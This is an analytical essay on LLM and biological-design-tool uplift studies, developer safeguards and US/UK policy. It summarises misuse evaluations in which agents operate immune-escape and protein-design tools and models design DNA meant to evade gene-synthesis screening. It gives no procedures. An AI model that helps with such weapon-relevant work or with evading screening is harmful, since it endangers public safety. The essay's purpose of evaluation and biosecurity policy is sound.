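LLMs probably helped novices in both the knowledge tests and the laboratory trial, but the estimates of how much differ. The lowest plausible figure from Zhang and colleagues, 2.63, is just above the highest from Hong and colleagues, 2.62. The comparison is rough because the numbers measure different things, but someone who used the computer-based result to estimate practical uplift would have expected a much larger effect than the laboratory trial found.

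Tacit knowledge is an obvious explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. People who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. These results fit the critics' 2023 argument that knowing what to do is only a small part of making a weapon.

But the participants also received bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the chat logs and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them, a problem that an LLM should be able to solve.

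In the original analysis, 56 people in the LLM group appeared to have requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which makes the practical work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at 41% (12 of 29).

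The true rate for novices with good advice may be lower, because the 29 who got this far may have been the better students. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed later anyway. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that the trial proves there is a barrier no chatbot can remove. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. That is a reason to expect more uplift if someone repeats the trial, but it doesn't show what novices would do with the better answers.

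In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak warn more broadly against relying on inexperience for security, since they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the people without LLMs grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor. Far fewer completed the whole sequence, however. SecureBio also wrote the virology test and helped run the study by Zhang and colleagues, so much of the case for worrying about novices comes from one organisation.

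Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that several people had lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the result and one another's predictions. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. In their judgement, then, risk would not rise in proportion to novices' laboratory success.

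Righetti points out that the trial directly tested only whether novices could do laboratory work. Sandbrink thought in 2023 that LLMs might already be helping experts move into neighbouring fields, which could matter more. According to Transformer, when Google and Anthropic asked people to try to misuse newer models, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. Experts are harder to recruit for a trial, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

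### How developers responded

AI companies acted before the laboratory results were available. Several had set thresholds of dangerous ability at which they would add stronger safeguards. Anthropic called its relevant level AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and applied it to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the decision was partly based on the company's own trials, which had found notable uplift for novices on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. They also note that earlier uplift studies tended to be very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. About two years before the decision, Anthropic had forecast that the risk might become serious in two to three years.

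In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections but acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in its tests would translate to the real world. Transformer notes that Anthropic had still not formally defined the next level, ASL-4, although it had promised to do so by the time its models reached ASL-3.

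These decisions were precautionary, and the Active Site result does not show that they were mistaken. Safeguards take months to build, and METR published Righetti's argument that companies should have them ready before a trial shows that they are urgently needed. But the filters companies added protect only models whose weights stay private.

### LLMs that operate biological tools

Sandbrink was most worried about LLMs and biological design tools (BDTs) in combination. In 2023, using a BDT took specialist knowledge, and it mostly still does for people working without an LLM. A journalist at Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a familiar protein in AlphaFold's database and found the results hard to follow.

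*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a 2026 RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues, tested whether LLM agents could take over this work. It covered seven models released between February and April 2026. Four were closed-weight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and three were open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

The researchers first asked which tool the agents would choose for a task. Thirty-two questions described only a function, such as designing a protein. Agents answered each one twice, once by choosing from a list of 53 tools and once by naming a tool without a list. Many scored at or near 80% in both formats. Another 29 questions described a realistic project with some potential for harm. Scores were lower on these, even among models that gave an answer to nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues caution that the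 second set may have been harder, since it was not a copy of the first with context added.

Lee and colleagues then asked agents to operate two tools, one that predicts how mutations help a virus escape immunity and one that designs proteins. Agents that agreed to try often succeeded, but few did so every time. In the immunity task, they usually understood the software but failed because of a single misstep or a small calculation error. Lee's team thought even an inexperienced person checking the work might catch many of these errors, but did not test this. Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help.

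Anthropic's and OpenAI's models often refused requests, or filters stopped them. In the immunity task, both companies' models declined all requests involving the more dangerous of two viruses. Low scores for these models therefore do not always mean low ability.

The study supports the first step of Sandbrink's argument about combining LLMs with BDTs, which is that an LLM can choose a suitable tool and sometimes run it. It doesn't measure uplift, because no group of people attempted the same tasks without an LLM. Lee and colleagues also didn't make any of the protein designs or check whether they would work. The claim that BDTs raise the ceiling of harm needs evidence that such designs work, which the novice trials don't provide either.

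There is more evidence on Sandbrink's nearest-term worry about biological design tools (BDTs), that their designs could evade gene synthesis screening. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that BDTs can produce proteins of concern that screening software misses, and other work suggesting that it is still difficult to use the tools to make a design that both evades detection and functions. Anthropic found a similar limit in a different test of its LLMs. Its models could design DNA that evaded screening or DNA that assembled correctly, but none could reliably do both.

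Better agents could also weaken the controls that Sandbrink proposed for some biological design tools. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute described a test of whether coding agents can recreate a biological tool from limited public information. The institute explained that keeping a tool private may do less to prevent misuse if an agent can rebuild it.

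### Open-weight models

In the RAND tests, open-weight models chose tools about as well as closed ones on the simple questions. Most models did well on these, so the result doesn't show that the two groups are equal at harder work. The clearer difference was that closed models often refused the riskier questions and open ones rarely did. An open model of similar ability would therefore be more useful to someone seeking help with a dangerous task, even before anyone modified it.

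Other RAND researchers had already reached a stronger conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, raised the risk, and that safety assessments had relied too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They drew partly on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can acquire difficult practical skills, but not how many more would succeed with an LLM, and chemistry is an imperfect guide to work with living agents.

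Soice and colleagues had wanted developers to leave the most dangerous papers out of training data. David Manheim went further, suggesting to Transformer that they leave out the microbiology of infectious disease altogether. He accepted that this would make models less useful for some research but thought it would also make them very hard to misuse. The exclusion would probably work best for models that answer from memory. The agents in the RAND study, however, could search the web and read a tool's documentation as they worked, and an agent that can look things up may not need to have learned them in training.

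Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Righetti proposed running large laboratory trials about twice a year, so that a company could tighten a model's safeguards if a trial found more uplift than expected. He noted that this works only when a release is reversible. The developer of an open-weight model would need the results before publishing, and the Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

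## The distinction in US and UK government documents

Governments began writing at length about AI and biological weapons in the autumn of 2023, while Sandbrink was still revising his paper. British officials cited him once. In other documents, officials used the terms "large language model" and "biological design tool" without citing him, or made a similar distinction in their own words. Without a citation, similar wording doesn't show that they used his paper, because other biosecurity researchers had adopted the same terms and "barriers to entry" was already a common policy phrase.

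### Executive order 14110

On 30 October 2023, a day after Sandbrink posted version 6 of his paper, President Biden signed executive order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order does not cite Sandbrink or use the term "biological design tool". Sandbrink cited the order in version 8 that December.

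Much of the order concerned what it called dual-use foundation models. To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. A model that met these criteria qualified even if it had safeguards. The order's first example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

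This resembles Sandbrink's claim that LLMs "will in particular lower barriers to biological misuse". But none of the definition's examples is a model that helps experts do greater biological harm, which is what Sandbrink means by a higher ceiling. The examples weren't a complete list, so such a model could have qualified. But most protein design programs were too small and too specialised to be foundation models under the definition.

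The order singled out biological models in its reporting rules. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make companies report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them. Companies also had to report safety tests, including any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

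In June 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model whose largest version took about 10^24 operations to train. That was ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

The lower threshold is the closest the order comes to Sandbrink's distinction, because it also depends on the data a model was trained on. But the order gives no reason for the number, and computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A model of plant proteins can take as much computing to train as a model of viruses. The reporting duty also fell on companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, which by definition learn from broad data, and a model trained mainly on genetic sequences hardly fits that description. Reporting a model did not prevent anyone from publishing its weights.

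Biden also commissioned two studies of biological risk. He told the Department of Homeland Security to assess which types of model posed CBRN risks and recommend how to oversee their training, publication and use. He told the Defense Department to hire the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study biosecurity, including the risks from generative models trained on biological data. The Academies were also to consider the security implications of training such models on government-held pathogen data.

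*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the term "BDTs" to explain these provisions. Readers who learned about the order from it could easily have thought the term was the government's own.

Biden gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework for screening gene synthesis orders. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require the researchers they funded to buy synthetic DNA from companies that followed the framework. Homeland Security would develop ways to stress-test the screening. The requirement was weaker than the universal screening Sandbrink wanted because it did not cover research without federal money.

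The order did not restrict open weights. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation" from publishing them, along with security risks such as the removal of safeguards, and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report within 270 days.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the reporting duties and the biological threshold. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

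According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), Homeland Security argued in its June 2024 report that AI lowers the barrier to experiments for designing new molecules. Officials were thus describing design work in terms of barriers, while Sandbrink had mainly associated it with the ceiling. The National Academies published their study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025, after the order had ended. They found that biological tools could design relatively simple molecules but not a new virus from scratch. That finding was already becoming outdated six months later, when scientists reported the AI-designed bacteriophage genomes.

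### The UK summit papers

The clearest use of Sandbrink's paper is in the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a note, officials cited his paper and defined biological design tools much as he had, as tools trained on biological data and used to design proteins and other agents. They updated the document in April 2025, but the change log lists only a new annex, so the citation was probably there at the time of the summit.

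The citation supports only a definition. For most of their claims about biology, officials relied on a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which they cited in six notes. NTI announced that report in London alongside the summit, in *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI Bioscience Technologies*. Officials also wrote that frontier AI would "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers, a claim that resembles Sandbrink's but came from another government assessment. Sandbrink's undated work for the Cabinet Office does not show that he contributed to the government's paper.

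Officials limited the discussion paper to general-purpose systems and excluded specialised ones such as AlphaFold. They made an exception for the combination of the two, which worried Sandbrink most, and wrote that frontier AI could operate specialised tools, make them more accessible and perhaps acquire similar abilities itself. They added that developers often publish biological design tools openly, which makes safeguards difficult. They cited the MIT classroom exercise on LLMs but warned that it was still unclear whether the models added anything to a web search, because studies did "not yet control for this". Critics of the case against open weights made the same objection that autumn.

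The UK Government Office for Science wrote one of the discussion paper's two annexes, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). None of its 189 notes cites Sandbrink, and it does not separate LLMs from biological tools. In one of its five scenarios for 2030, terrorist groups try to develop biological weapons with highly capable open-source systems. Most experts the office consulted, however, thought open models would not catch up with those of the leading companies.

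The other annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is the assessment behind the sentence about barriers to entry, and it draws partly on intelligence. Officials expected AI to help violent groups assemble knowledge about weapons, while equipment, components and tacit knowledge remained obstacles. They thought those obstacles were already shrinking and that AI could speed this up. This is close to Sandbrink's argument about barriers, but the annex has no citations, so nothing in it connects the assessment to him.

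The UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction for participants, drew a similar distinction. It focused on general-purpose frontier models and also included, in some cases, "specific narrow AI" with dangerous abilities. It classified systems by how many tasks they can do, whereas Sandbrink classified them by the data they learned from. Both methods put ChatGPT and RFdiffusion in different categories. They could give different results for a large model that learned only from genomes but could do many kinds of biological work. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on 1 November, also covers both general-purpose models and relevant narrow ones. It names biotechnology as an area of particular concern and cites no research.

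The discussions at Bletchley were mostly about general-purpose models. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), one roundtable concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons, among other attacks. The summary gives no evidence for this, and a few months later RAND's study found no significant effect on attack planning. Another roundtable noted that nobody can withdraw an open model after release, but wanted the discussion to weigh the benefits too.

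### Two US reports in 2024

*Risks of AIxBio* (January 2024) makes the fullest use of Sandbrink's categories. Staff at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to advise it, organised the two-page paper around LLMs and BDTs. Sandbrink is not among its ten sources, and the staff adapted its main table from a CSET explainer, so any influence he had may have come through other writers. The paper does not necessarily represent the commission's views.

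The table sorts risks by the type of tool and the skill of the user:

| User | LLM | BDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Amateur** | Could wrongly believe they know enough to make a weapon | None of concern at present |
| **Expert** | None of concern at present | Could design more harmful pathogens or evade screening, with a small chance of doing harm by accident |

This division is stricter than Sandbrink's. He thought LLMs might already be helping experts move into neighbouring fields, whereas the commission's staff saw no current risk from experts using them. Yet the same table lists as an advantage for experts that an LLM could help them "brainstorm ideas for development or dispersal of new pathogens", which seems to be a risk as well.

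The staff concluded that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet and could not supply hands-on training. They cited a small RAND study for this, though it could not rule out a moderate effect. They also wrote that an LLM that would help amateurs operate a sophisticated BDT was "still far from a reality", but noted that one company had just announced a chatbot its own employees could use to control a set of BDTs. By spring 2026, RAND was testing LLM agents that could sometimes operate such tools.

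The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, published the department's answer on open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency took its account of the danger from Biden's order. In the chapter on risks, *Public Safety*, officials considered whether open models lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, which is nearly the order's wording.

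NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence about marginal risk to justify restricting open weights. Officials did not know how much danger open models added to what was already available, and they had little technical understanding of how well different safeguards worked. They acknowledged that the protections on closed models might prove very valuable. They therefore recommended that the government gather evidence and keep the option of restricting some future classes of model. Sandbrink had reached a similar position by version 6 of his paper.

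When NTIA set out the case for restrictions in *Policy Approaches*, it considered biological models separately. It wrote that limiting access to specific models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to produce. Sandbrink had doubted that restrictions would stop the skilled people he expected to misuse such models.

### From "design tools" to "biological tools"

By early 2024, officials and their advisers were using "biological design tool" (BDT) for systems that do not design anything. The British discussion paper gives AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, as an example. CSET also called AlphaFold a BDT, and the commission's staff described BDTs as producing biological predictions and simulations. The broader term "biological tool" fits these systems better.

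In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Smith, Rose and colleagues use the term for narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data. They argue that people could misuse such tools at several steps in developing a weapon, so a definition limited to design would leave out some of the risk.

The wider term also covers many tools that pose little danger. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum therefore narrowed the group again, focusing on tools that materially help with work such as biological design, engineering and experimental planning. A regulator who adopts the wider term will need a similar test to decide which tools to cover.

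The main international review covers only general-purpose systems. At Bletchley, the UK government announced that the countries present would support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes the 2026 edition, which the UK's AI Security Institute published with the support of more than 30 countries. Its writers found growing concern about biological weapons, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Because of its scope, the report is a better guide to the risks Sandbrink associated with LLMs than to those he associated with specialised tools.

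### Screening and release since 2025

OSTP published the gene synthesis framework in April 2024. In May 2025, Trump's executive order 14292, on the safety of biological research, gave the office 90 days to revise or replace it, but the deadline passed in August without a new version. In *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, the administration proposed going further than Biden had, by requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and by enforcing this instead of relying on suppliers' voluntary declarations. The requirement was still tied to federal funding, as it had been in Biden's order. Screening has had support under both presidents, but putting it into effect has been harder than endorsing it.

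The same plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models. In June 2026, however, Trump signed executive order 14409. The Congressional Research Service says the order expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *Lawfare* argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice.

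Early access could matter most for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them after release. But the order creates a category of "covered frontier models", which does little to address specialised biological tools published by university laboratories.

### One set of rules or two

People increasingly use the two kinds of system together, which is the strongest reason to doubt that separate rules will work. The Frontier Model Forum argues that frontier AI and biological tools may together create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. A regulator who tested the LLM and the tool separately could pass both and miss the risks of combining them. The AI Security Institute's concern that coding agents could rebuild private tools is another reason to doubt separate rules.

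Smith and colleagues nevertheless expect biological tools to need different measures from frontier models. A few large companies train the leading LLMs and can pay for safety teams, expert testers and constant monitoring. The makers of biological tools include many academic groups, in dozens of countries, that could not afford to meet the same requirements.

A chatbot can refuse a request that reveals a harmful purpose, but a protein model may receive only a sequence or a set of desired properties, which look much the same whether the user is developing a vaccine or a weapon. Checking who the user is may therefore work better than relying on the model to refuse. Protein models have fewer users than chatbots, so these checks would burden fewer people, but Sandbrink's objection still applies because a malicious expert may have good credentials.

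The growing overlap is a good reason to test LLMs and biological tools together, but not to give their makers the same duties. An LLM company can test its agent with the most worrying public tools before release and limit what the agent does with them afterwards. An academic group that publishes a protein model can't test it with agents that don't exist yet, but it can decide which data to train on and whether to publish the weights. For the few most dangerous tools, a government could reasonably ask the group to justify both choices.
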